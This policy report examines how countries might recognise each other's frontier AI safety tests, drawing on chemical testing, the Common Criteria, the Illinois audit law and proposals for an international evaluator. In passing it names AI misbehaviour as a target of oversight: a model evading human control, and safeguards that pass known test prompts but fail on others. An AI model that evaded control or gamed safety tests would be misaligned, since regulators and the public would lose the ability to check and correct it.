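When countries accept each other's tests of chemicals and IT products, companies get most of the savings because they pay for the tests. Governments pay for their own institutes' tests of frontier AI, so they would get a larger share of any savings.

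### Issuing and accepting members in the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are an international standard for checking a manufacturer's claims about a product's security. The manufacturer states its claims in a document called a Security Target and pays an accredited laboratory to test them. A national certification body oversees the laboratory and issues the certificate.

Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* lists 18 countries that issue certificates and accept those of others, and 18 that only accept them. More may have joined since, because ICCC's *Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) New Member Signing Ceremony* announced a signing for 29 September 2026. As in the Network's joint tests, population does not determine a country's role. Small, rich countries such as Norway, Singapore and Qatar issue certificates, while Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Pakistan only accept them.

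A country that wants to issue certificates must first show existing issuers that it applies the standard as they do. In a shadow certification, their experts watch its certification body oversee a real evaluation. Members then assess one another periodically. A member that only accepts certificates doesn't need to pass this check, because it issues none for others to rely on.

Countries can also change roles. The UK used to issue certificates but now only accepts them. An older list in *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's federal cybersecurity office (BSI), still includes it as an issuer. British buyers can still rely on products that 18 other countries certify, but if AISI stopped testing frontier models, its partners would have far fewer alternatives.

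Members recognise only part of what an issuer certifies. The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means that evaluators have examined the product more closely, not necessarily that it is more secure. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, members recognise EAL1 and EAL2 certificates for any product. They recognise certificates up to EAL4 only if the product meets a "collaborative protection profile", an agreed set of security requirements for one type of product. Without such a profile, other members treat a certificate at EAL3 or above as if it were EAL2.

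Until 2014, members recognised certificates up to EAL4 for any product. But at higher levels evaluators study more of the design and attempt harder attacks, so the outcome depends more on their skill and judgement. Laboratories in two countries could do quite different work for the same level. A profile narrows these differences because it comes with specific tests. For example, a group of manufacturers, government agencies, testing laboratories and academics wrote the profile for network devices. The group, ND iTC (2025), published version 4.0 of the accompanying test document in November 2025. A group for drive encryption was also revising its tests that autumn and asked the public for comments.

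Cyprus, with about a million people, joined the arrangement as an accepting member in July 2025. Its Digital Security Authority says the arrangement aims, among other things, to keep standards high and consistent and to improve the supply of evaluated products. A Cypriot hospital can now buy a firewall certified by a Norwegian body, without Cyprus needing its own laboratory or certification body. If a certification body needed ten people at €150,000 each per year, Cyprus would save €1.5 million a year, or about €1.50 per inhabitant. Accepting members also sit on the arrangement's management committee, so Cyprus has a say in how the system develops.

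The hospital still needs someone who can read a certificate's supporting documents. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Certified products*, every certificate must come with its Security Target and a certification report that includes advice on secure use. If the hospital ignores them, it may not notice that the evaluators never tested a feature it depends on. The Centre also warns that a certificate is neither an endorsement nor a warranty.

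### How far frontier AI meets the same conditions

Both systems depend on five conditions, and AI evaluation meets none of them fully.

| Condition | Chemicals | IT products | Frontier AI today |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stable object to test | The same molecule everywhere | A named version of a product | Downloaded open-weight models, but rarely closed ones |
| An agreed method | OECD Test Guidelines | A common standard and profiles | Voluntary advice |
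| Checked laboratories | National inspectors, whom the OECD evaluates | Issuers that assess one another | No common inspection |
| Results that evaluators can disclose | Data for each regulator | A report with every certificate | Some results, but often not those on biology or unrepaired flaws |
| Similar risks in each country | Similar toxicity, different exposure | Similar flaws, different uses | Similar hacking ability, but safeguards that vary by language |

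Caffeine is the same molecule whether it comes from Brazil or Japan, so a good toxicity study can remain useful for decades. Software changes faster, so Common Criteria certificates are valid for a limited time. sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a searchable collection of certificates, lists one for a Juniper network switch that dates from June 2026 and moves to the archive after two years. A French certificate for identity-card software from the same day lasts five years.

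Even two years would be too long for a closed AI model. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 about three months after Fable 5. A developer can also change a model's filters or hidden instructions without changing its name, so a foreign institute may not know whether it is using the version that another institute tested. It could rerun a sample of the questions to check, but a score near 50% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which would hide many important changes.

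Open-weight models are much more like chemicals in this respect. Two institutes can compare checksums (short codes computed from a file) to confirm they have downloaded identical weights. Results about the model's abilities then apply to both copies. Results about its safeguards are less likely to stay valid, because anyone with a copy can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

The lack of an agreed method is harder to solve. The Network's best-practice document is only advice, and the British and American institutes' opposite results for o1 on cyber-attacks suggest how much the choice of test can matter. A common method would make results easier to compare. But while a chemist can do a toxicity test well by following the guideline exactly, an AI evaluator who uses the same prompt and token limit for every model may miss what some of them can do. NAAIMES therefore advises evaluators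 to adjust their prompts to each model. This means results can still depend on the evaluator's skill, and differences in skill led Common Criteria members to limit recognition.

This affects negative results more than positive ones. If AISI shows that a model took over a simulated company network, another government can check the transcript and accept that the model has this ability. If AISI reports that the model failed, the other government also has to trust that the testers tried hard enough. Countries could therefore sensibly recognise positive results long before they recognise claims that a model cannot do something dangerous.

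Accepting another country's tests is also harder for AI because publishing the questions can make the results misleading. The OECD can publish its test guidelines because doing so doesn't change how a chemical behaves. A firewall manufacturer can prepare for a published test, but if it adds a missing security feature to pass, the buyer gets a better firewall. An AI model trained to refuse 500 known dangerous requests may still answer others. If evaluators keep the questions private to avoid this, other countries have to accept the results without seeing the questions.

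That makes checks on evaluators more important, and they would be relatively cheap. If three experts from other institutes each spent two weeks visiting an evaluator, rerunning some of its tests and reading its transcripts, their time would cost about £20,000 at the £150,000 a year assumed earlier. Such inspectors could have caught the wrong file name that made a task fail in the July 2025 exercise. The Network doesn't need further advances in AI science to start these visits.

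Secrecy would still limit what some countries could accept. A chemicals regulator can receive a full study without publishing it, but AISI withholds some findings, such as its 2024 findings on biology. An institute could issue a public summary and give trusted governments a confidential annex. Other countries couldn't check the conclusion and might reasonably give it less weight.

Differences between countries matter less when a test measures a hazard rather than a risk. Toxicologists use "hazard" for properties such as the dose at which a pesticide causes harm, while the risk also depends on how much of it people encounter. Countries share data on the hazard and judge the risk for themselves. An AI model's ability to break into a standard network is a hazard in this sense, and is much the same in Nairobi and London. The risk also depends on how many hospitals run such networks, which varies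 by country. But a safeguard can work in English and fail in Kiswahili, so testing it in English doesn't show whether it works in Kiswahili.

Even if AI evaluation met all five conditions, recognition would save money only where several countries would otherwise demand their own tests. Companies benefit from MAD because many governments require safety data before a chemical goes on sale, but most governments require no test of a frontier model. In the earlier cost example, test runs for ten models a year cost each country £2 million. By the OECD's formula, recognition would save £6.3 million a year if ten countries required these tests and would otherwise refuse 35% of foreign results, but only £0.7 million if two countries did.

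A small country that can already read AISI's reports for free would also gain less from formal acceptance than Cyprus gained from the Common Criteria. The country could gain more by using recognised results in its own decisions. For instance, its health ministry might buy a chatbot only if an inspected institute had tested the underlying model in the local language.

### Recognising narrow tests first

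AISI considered the science of evaluation too young to certify that a model is safe. If so, governments have a good reason to wait before recognising each other's general claims of safety, but a weaker reason to wait before recognising a single result, such as a model's score on a named test with fixed settings.

The two older systems also developed in steps. OECD members accepted each other's data for eight years before they agreed to inspect laboratories. Recognition still applies only to the product types that a country's inspectors cover. Common Criteria members limited recognition for products without an agreed profile rather than wait until all laboratories did identical work at higher levels.

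The Network could begin with three kinds of result:

- scores of open-weight models on a fixed cyber benchmark, with the same software, settings and token limit
- positive findings that come with a full transcript, such as a model's takeover of a cyber range
- refusals of harmful requests in one language, with marks from native speakers

Kenya would be in a stronger position if its institute became a recognised issuer for Kiswahili tests. It could do this after an inspection, and for those tests alone, just as a country can join MAD for pesticides alone. Tanzania and Uganda could then accept most of its results without repeating the work. Kenya would need to run the models itself or have a firm agreement with an institute that does. A new institute could start as a provisional member that accepts others' results while it learns to meet the same standard.

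Accepting each other's narrow tests would save countries only a modest amount. At the assumed price, the standard cyber test in July 2025 would have cost at most about £30,000 per model in tokens. If ten countries accepted one run instead of each doing their own, they would save up to £270,000 per model. That would cover inspections of ten institutes at £20,000 each, but it would not pay for a small evaluator. The most expensive work, such as expert red-teaming and studies of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, depends heavily on judgement or secret information, so it would probably be among the last to qualify for mutual acceptance.

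A recognised score could also mislead buyers. A company might advertise that ten governments had accepted a test of its model, and a hospital might take this to mean that those governments considered the model safe. Each result should therefore state the model version, language and settings tested, and list the dangers that the test did not cover.

An AI test result that other countries accept should also have an end date. Common Criteria certificates once had none, and *Certificate validity*, from the European group of certification bodies SOG-IS, warned that a certified product could become unsuitable over time as attackers learned more. For AI, the test can also become too easy, sometimes in less than a year. If a committee took two years to agree on such a test, the best models would already be able to pass it by the time the committee approved it.

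## Audits paid for by AI developers

Companies that sell chemicals or firewalls pay for tests that many governments then rely on. Illinois has applied a similar idea to frontier AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report, which any government will be able to read for free. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), an analysis by a US law firm, describes the law as a move from asking companies to document how they manage AI risks to asking them to show that their procedures work.

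### What the Illinois audit checks

The act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A developer of such a model needs an audit only if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with such a model but little revenue would still have to publish basic information and report serious incidents.

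Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyber-attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

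The auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework, published the required reports on new models and avoided misleading statements about risk. It also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. The Illinois act limits the compliance check to one section, which excludes the duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours and the protections for whistleblowers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering the act's obligations.

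The act does not require the auditor to test a model. Suppose a company's framework promises to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons before the model is released. The auditor checks whether the company ran the tests and acted on the results as promised. If the tests were poor but met the terms of the framework, the company could still pass.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting technical experts in frontier AI safety, so a large accounting firm could qualify by working with specialists.

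The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first becomes large enough, whichever is later. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It can remove trade secrets and anything that could harm its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, but it must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The act entitles the state only to the redacted report, but it exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom of information requests, so lawmakers seem to have expected that officials might sometimes obtain one.

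A developer that skips its audit risks a fine of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. If an audit cost £2 million (about $2.7 million at the exchange rate used earlier), the first fine would be cheaper than the audit. The fine alone is therefore a weak incentive, though large companies may care more about their reputation.

### California, the White House accord and embedded evaluators

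By July 2026, no other US state had audit requirements as strict as those of Illinois. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the frontier AI laws of California and New York do not require independent audits.

California has since passed a law to regulate the auditors. From 1 January 2029, they must register with the state before they can sell an audit of whether a company's AI controls meet California law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The law doesn't require any company to buy one. Registered auditors can't review their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. They also can't assign anyone who worked for the company on the same subject in the previous 12 months. The auditor gives its report to the company, and the law doesn't require the company to publish it.

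A second law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to act by 2028 on choosing and regulating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in AI risk. Each organization will report annually to the agency and the legislature. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the scheme as voluntary. An early version would have given developers of certified models some protection in injury lawsuits, which might have persuaded them to take part, but the summary of the final law doesn't mention it.

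At the federal level, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that it is a single page long. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

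- internal controls on their models
- an internal team to check that these controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator to check them again
- a board committee that receives the reports of both

The accord does not create a common auditor or choose a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet to set standards themselves. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes them calling the controls and audits critical whether or not the law requires them, and saying "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the commitments should give people more confidence in the technology. But under the quoted terms, auditors report to the company's board, and the companies do not promise to give the public or any government a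 copy of the reports.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to host embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. Embedded evaluators could follow a model through training and see problems that an annual visit would miss, but they could also grow close to the staff they are supposed to check. Their value to other countries will depend on who employs them, who can remove them and what they can publish.

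### What makes such an audit credible

AEF-1, a standard that Stosz and colleagues published in 2025, sets minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need at least open-ended access to query the model, and ideally access to its internals. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time, and control over the evaluation's scope, its methods and how the results are presented. They must be open about their methods.

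An auditor who mainly reads company records needs less computing power than an evaluator, but the other conditions apply to both. None of the three American schemes meets them all.

| Condition | Illinois law | California registry | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, with limits on notes and copies | No right of access, but auditors must report gaps | Not defined |
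| Independence | No shared financial interests or fees tied to results | Broader rules on conflicts and past employment | "Independent", without a definition |
| Time | Every year, with no minimum length | Not set | Not set |
| Method | Generally accepted auditing standards | Recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist | Companies will develop standards |
| Publication | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Report goes to the company | Reports go to a board committee |

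Illinois has the strongest publication requirements and formally gives auditors good access to documents. But it does not mention access to the model, so a developer could argue that an auditor checking compliance doesn't need it. The developer can also make auditors work on its premises and stop them from taking notes or copies. These restrictions protect secrets, but they make it harder for an auditor to show later how it reached its conclusions. They could also cause problems for an auditor that wanted to use the same work in California, where the law requires auditors to keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years.

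Illinois could easily set a minimum time for audits, much as the EU's code of practice does for evaluations.

An Illinois audit could rise above the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels, because the auditor has a legal right to see relevant documents. But an auditor who only reads them still depends on the company having recorded its tests honestly. For the audit to reach the second level, the auditor would probably have to check more independently, for instance by interviewing the testers, comparing the original logs with the published scores and rerunning a sample of tests. The law allows these checks but doesn't clearly require them. Two audits under the same law could therefore deserve very different amounts of trust, and readers would need to look closely at the methods section that every report must include.

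### One report in Mauritius

Mauritius has about 1.2 million people and is not a member of the Network. If a developer whose chatbot is popular there received its audit report on 1 October 2028, it would have to publish the redacted version by 31 October. Mauritian officials could then read the same version as the attorney general of Illinois.

| Information | Mauritius | Illinois | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
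| Audit findings | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report | Full report |
| Company's framework | Published version | Published version | Unredacted version |
| Risks from models used inside the company | Only what the company publishes | Regular summaries, normally every three months | Materials needed for the audit |
| Serious incidents | Anonymised totals, if the state publishes them | Individual reports | Outside the compliance check |

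If the company released a model before finishing the biological tests that its framework required, the auditor would have to describe this deviation in the report, explain the reason for it and add any recommendations. Mauritius would learn that the company had broken its promise, and could ask hospitals to wait before installing the model. It would probably not learn which dangerous questions the model answered, because the company could remove those details to protect public safety.

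A clean audit report could also leave out what matters most locally. Many Mauritians speak Mauritian Creole at home. If the company's framework requires tests only in English, the company can pass its audit without anyone checking whether the safeguards work in Creole. The act makes developers list the languages that each new model supports. If Creole is not on the list, officials should assume that nobody has tested the safeguards in Creole and try some prompts themselves.

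To question the findings, Mauritius would need someone who understands audits, a specialist in AI evaluation and a security engineer. They would have to work out whether the auditor saw original test results or only summaries, how many staff it interviewed and whether the audit covered the model sold in Mauritius. If each spent two weeks on a report, their time would cost about £17,000 at the £150,000 a year assumed earlier. Reviewing one report a year from each of six developers would cost about £104,000, a tenth of the reading team's £1 million budget.

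This team would have no right to an answer from the auditor. The act requires developers to give people a way to contact them, but developers don't have to reply to a foreign official. The EU could use its legal powers to demand the full report from a company on its market. Mauritius would have to bargain, perhaps by making a confidential briefing from the auditor a condition of buying the chatbot for public hospitals. Small states that bought the chatbot together would have a better chance of getting a briefing.

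### How much public money it saves

At the assumed £2 million per audit, six developers would spend £12 million a year. If ten governments each commissioned their own audits of the same companies, the total would be £120 million. Most of the £108 million difference would not be a real saving, because few governments would have commissioned any audits. The main benefit for a country like Mauritius is that it would get new information without having to do more than read the audits.

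The arrangement also costs Illinois little. The act charges each large developer a proportional share of the cost of administering it. Developers may pass these costs on to customers, and users abroad would then contribute too, roughly in proportion to what they spend on AI.

An audit has a fixed cost, so it takes the largest share of revenue from the smallest companies that need one. The assumed fee would be about 0.5% of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold and about 0.005% for one with $50 billion. The threshold is a sensible way to protect small developers, as long as none of them builds a model as dangerous as the largest companies' models.

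Audits do not replace an institute like AISI, because someone still has to design tests that the company did not choose. Governments that cut their evaluation budgets because developers pay for audits would lose the evidence from those tests.

### When the audited company pays

An auditor that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient. Suppose it makes £400,000 profit on each annual audit and expects to keep the client for five more years, worth £2 million. If a harsh report made it 25 percentage points more likely to lose the client, that report would cost it £500,000 on average, more than a year's profit. The Illinois ban on fees that depend on the findings doesn't remove this pressure, since the developer can still hire a different firm the next year.

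Illinois could reduce the problem with a levy. It already charges large developers for administration costs, so it could add audit fees to that charge and pay the auditors itself. The state agency would assign each company an auditor for a fixed term, such as three years. A company could object to an auditor for having a conflict of interest but not for having a reputation for being strict. The agency would need enough expertise to choose auditors well. Some companies might cooperate less with an auditor they had not picked, so the law would have to define the auditor's access more firmly than it does now.

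A levy would not make auditors fully independent if their other work depended on the company. An auditor that wanted early access to the company's next model for its own research would have the same reason to hold back criticism as a research team that relies on a developer's credits. The agency that assigns auditors could ask about such plans before each appointment.

A public supervisor could also check the auditors' work. If it re-examined one randomly chosen report in six each year, an auditor with one client would have a 60% chance of being checked at least once in five years. California's registry is a partial model. Its agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor, but it does not routinely receive audit reports. The audited company receives them but is unlikely to complain about a lenient audit. The law partly makes up for this by protecting auditors' employees who report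 misconduct.

Supervising auditors would also cost money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gives an official estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running an earlier version of the bill's auditor registry. If only 20 firms registered and their fees had to cover the $5 million, each would pay $250,000 a year, which could keep smaller auditors out. The registry covers more than frontier AI, so many more firms may register, and the fees may be lower.

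### Too few auditors

As with the EU's outside evaluators, strict conflict-of-interest rules could exclude many of the few qualified auditors. If ten firms had the skills and six had helped a company design its safety tests, only four could audit those tests without reviewing their own work. Some of those four might already be busy with a competitor.

Accounting firms could add capacity, since accountants know how to check whether a company's controls work. California lets licensed accountants follow their own professional rules in place of some of the registry's requirements, and Illinois accepts firms that contract technical specialists. But accounting firms would have to hire from the same small group of AI experts as everyone else, including the national institutes. Higher pay for auditors could make it more expensive for a small country to staff its own reading team.

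Training would help more in the long run. Part of a levy could pay to train auditors, with some places reserved for people from countries without a developer. A Mauritian official who had spent a year on such audits would be much better at spotting what a report left out. Developers and the US government might object to letting foreign officials see company secrets, so these trainees might have to start with less sensitive work.

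### Standards from the developer's home country

An audit under American rules reflects American priorities. The Illinois act's $1 billion threshold for property damage equals about 0.003% of US GDP but around 7% of Mauritius's, which is about $15 billion a year. A cyber-attack that caused $200 million of damage in Mauritius would be a national disaster, but it would not count as a catastrophic risk under the act unless it also killed or seriously injured more than 50 people.

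The Illinois General Assembly also let developers comply with the act by following a federal standard, if the state agency designates it as equivalent and it requires independent audits. The White House accord would probably not qualify, because its published terms do not cover reporting serious incidents. The act has no similar provision for foreign standards, so a developer that had passed a thorough audit in Europe would still need one for Illinois. European authorities would not have to accept the Illinois report either.

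Other countries could still influence what the auditor checks. The act requires each developer's framework to describe its approach to incorporating international standards. If the Network published a standard for testing safeguards in less common languages, developers would have to explain how they dealt with such standards. If a company promised to follow this one, its auditor would have to check whether it did. A company could decline to adopt the standard, but it would have to state its position publicly, and Mauritius could use that when deciding which chatbot to buy.

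Small states could also ask for an annex to the main audit, with a few extra questions about local languages or smaller disasters. This would cost much less than a separate audit because the auditor would already be in the company's offices with the right documents. If ten countries split the cost of a £100,000 annex equally, each would pay £10,000. The developer would have to agree, since Illinois law gives foreign governments no right to add questions.

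## Proposals for a common international evaluator

Other countries can read the report from an Illinois audit but have no say in what the auditor checks. In the autumn of 2026, leaders of more than 20 countries signed at least one of two declarations that could lead to an international evaluator with its own members, though neither declaration created one.

### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly. It has three parts. Companies should test models before release and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in all regions have access to "scientific capacity, expertise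 and trusted evaluation". UN members should build on existing bodies and "explore creating" an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The phrase about trusted evaluation matters most to small states, but it is vague. It could mean that a government need only publish its institute's reports, or that a country such as Iceland, with about 400,000 people, could ask a trusted institute to test a model in Icelandic. The leaders did not say which they meant or who would pay.

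Press reports disagree on who signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The official text names 22 people from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* gives the same total but calls Singapore the only Asian country involved, although Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates also signed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), published a day later, counts 21 countries and the Commission. Either another country had joined by then or someone counted Finland twice.

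The signatories include Iceland, Estonia, Bahrain, Latvia and Moldova, which each have fewer than three million people. Five of the Network's ten members also signed: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU, through the Commission's president. The other five (the United States, the UK, France, Japan and South Korea) did not sign, nor did China or India.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the Call and repeated its proposal for an institution (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). But the Call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier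 AI models*, 2026).

### The Paris Call and its repository

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared standards, tools and methods. The declaration came out of a meeting that France's president, Emmanuel Macron, held on 9 November with about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers.

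ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the framework will draw on the Network's work. Evaluations will focus on cyber-attacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository. They will consider a specific mechanism for international cooperation.

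dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* lists six states as the first signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The leaders of the UK, Japan and Sierra Leone took part but were not among the first signatories, nor was the United States, which sent its Treasury secretary. No EU officials were listed as participants. Macron nevertheless wrote that he had secured commitments from everyone, according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten AI companies signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Canada's Cohere, but not Google or Meta.

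All six states except France had already signed the Call for Control. Of the six, only Canada and France are members of the Network in their own right, so most of the institutes that have taken part in joint tests belong to governments that had not signed.

The French communiqué sets no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered AISI's expertise and wants AI to be a priority of the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. That presidency may be the next good opportunity to settle the details. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models.

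The repository could be useful even if the rest of the plan stalls. A small country's reading team could find results in one place and compare them more easily. Five staff to run it would cost £750,000 a year, at the £150,000 per person assumed earlier. Each entry should record who ran the test, because developers are among the signatories and a company's own result deserves less trust than an independent one.

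It will be harder to agree on what counts as "non-sensitive". The signatories want evaluations to concentrate on weapons and cyber-attacks, where institutes have the most reason to withhold results. The repository might therefore contain many scores on easy cyber tasks but few on biology, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the biological risk is low. To prevent this, contributors could list every test they run and mark the results they withhold, so that Kenya would at least know which institute to ask for them.

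### Three possible designs

Governments could build a common evaluator in at least three ways. They could give the Network a secretariat and a joint fund. A group of middle powers (countries with some economic or diplomatic weight, but far less than the United States or China) could own a testing centre. Or UN members could create a body modelled on the IAEA. The staff numbers and budgets in the table are assumptions.

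| | Network secretariat and fund | Middle-power centre | UN-linked body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 10 | 60 | 200 |
| Annual budget | £5m | £24m | £60m |
| Who runs the tests | National institutes | The centre | Mostly national institutes, which the body inspects |
| Access to closed models | Whatever each institute has | Contracts with developers | Treaty rights, in countries that ratify |
| Who decides | Member institutes | Governments that own it | All members, with a smaller board |
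| Who pays | Members and donors | Owners, by an agreed formula | All members, on a UN-style scale |

**The Network secretariat** would be the quickest to set up because it needs no treaty. Its staff would cost £1.5 million, leaving £3.5 million for new tasks, translations, inspections of evaluators and the Paris repository. The fund could also pay £300,000 a year for two engineers at Kenya's institute, so that Kenya could run its own models. But a secretariat would not provide new access to closed models, and countries without an institute would have no seat unless the Network created a second type of membership for them.

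**A middle-power centre** would employ its own evaluators, so its owners would depend less on AISI. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a partial precedent, since its member states own it together and pay largely in proportion to national income. The centre's owners could make access to closed models for testing a condition of government purchases, but that would not overcome a US order like the one that cut off foreign users in June.

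EU countries would have another reason to hesitate, because they already pay for the AI Office. They would avoid paying twice if the AI Office bought some of its tests from the centre instead of from contractors.

Some middle powers may also want to build models together. The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) describes a blueprint for this by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others. If the same countries owned both the model and the evaluation centre, the centre would have excellent access to the model. But it would be judging its owners' product, so outsiders would want another evaluator to check its findings.

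**A UN-linked body** could have the widest membership. The IAEA, for example, has about 180 member states, around 2,500 staff and a regular budget of more than €400 million a year. Its inspectors check countries' declarations of nuclear material with measurements, cameras and seals. An AI body could be much smaller because none of the functions in the Call for Control requires it to test every model itself. It could set standards, inspect national institutes and call a meeting when two institutes independently found that a model had crossed a threshold.

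The comparison with the IAEA has limits. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but the result of an AI test depends partly on how skilfully the evaluator prompts the model. Anyone with access to a model's weights can also copy them quickly. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five states it recognises as nuclear powers from the inspections it requires of other members, and the United States and China could demand a similar exemption for the models that matter most.

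For a very small state, the UN-linked body would probably be the cheapest to join. The lowest share any member pays of the UN's regular budget is 0.001%, which would come to £600 a year on a budget of £60 million. Even so, the Network secretariat looks like the best first step, because both larger designs would need common methods and inspected institutes, and a secretariat could start on these while governments negotiated.

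### Dividing £24 million among ten states

If ten signatories of the Call for Control jointly owned a centre, they would pay £24 million a year: £9 million for 60 staff, £3 million for a secure facility, £6 million for new tasks and cyber ranges, £2 million for human baselines and £4 million to test 20 models.

Let *B* be the budget, *n* the number of members and *g* a member's share of their combined GDP. If the members split a fraction *a* of the budget equally and the rest by GDP, each pays

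*B* × [*a*/*n* + (1 − *a*)*g*].

With *a* = 1, all countries pay the same amount, and with *a* = 0, their shares depend only on GDP. The mixed rule in the table uses *a* = 0.1. The GDP figures are round numbers that add up to $12 trillion.

| Country | GDP | Equal shares | By GDP | Mixed rule | Mixed rule, per inhabitant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | $5,000bn | £2.40m | £10.00m | £9.24m | 11p |
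| Canada | $2,250bn | £2.40m | £4.50m | £4.29m | 10p |
| Australia | $1,850bn | £2.40m | £3.70m | £3.57m | 13p |
| Netherlands | $1,300bn | £2.40m | £2.60m | £2.58m | 14p |
| Singapore | $570bn | £2.40m | £1.14m | £1.27m | 21p |
| Norway | $520bn | £2.40m | £1.04m | £1.18m | 21p |
| Finland | $310bn | £2.40m | £0.62m | £0.80m | 14p |
| Kenya | $130bn | £2.40m | £0.26m | £0.47m | 1p |
| Estonia | $50bn | £2.40m | £0.10m | £0.33m | 24p |
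| Moldova | $20bn | £2.40m | £0.04m | £0.28m | 12p |

If members paid equal shares, Moldova would owe £2.4 million, more than twice the cost of the small reading team described earlier. As a share of GDP, its payment would be 250 times Germany's. If members paid in proportion to GDP, Moldova would owe only £40,000, but Germany would pay more than 40% of the budget and would probably expect more influence in return.

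The mixed rule fits the centre's costs fairly well. Some services, such as a liaison officer and help with reading results, cost about the same for every member, and the equal contribution of £240,000 per country could pay for these. Members would share the cost of the facility and the tests by GDP.

A country's GDP does not show how poor its people are. Kenya's economy is more than twice as large as Estonia's, but its income per person is a small fraction of Estonia's. The members could waive the equal part of the bill for Kenya and Moldova. This would cost £480,000 a year and raise the other eight members' bills by about 2%.

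### Who would gain by staying out

If the centre published everything, a country could stay out, read the same reports and save its whole contribution. Norway would save £1.18 million a year, which the other nine could cover by each paying about 5% more. If Moldova stayed out instead, the others would pay only 1.2% more. Without Germany, the others would have to pay 63% more, so Germany can't expect the centre to carry on unchanged if it stays out.

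Let *c* be a country's contribution, *b* the value it gets from published results, *m* the value of benefits reserved for members, and *q* the chance that the centre would fail if the country stayed out. Joining is worthwhile if

*m* + *qb* > *c*.

For Norway, *q* is close to zero, so joining would make sense only if the benefits reserved for members were worth more than £1.18 million a year. Germany's *q* is much higher, and the published results alone might justify joining. Countries like Norway and Singapore therefore have the strongest incentive to free-ride, because they would save a useful sum and could expect the others to manage without them.

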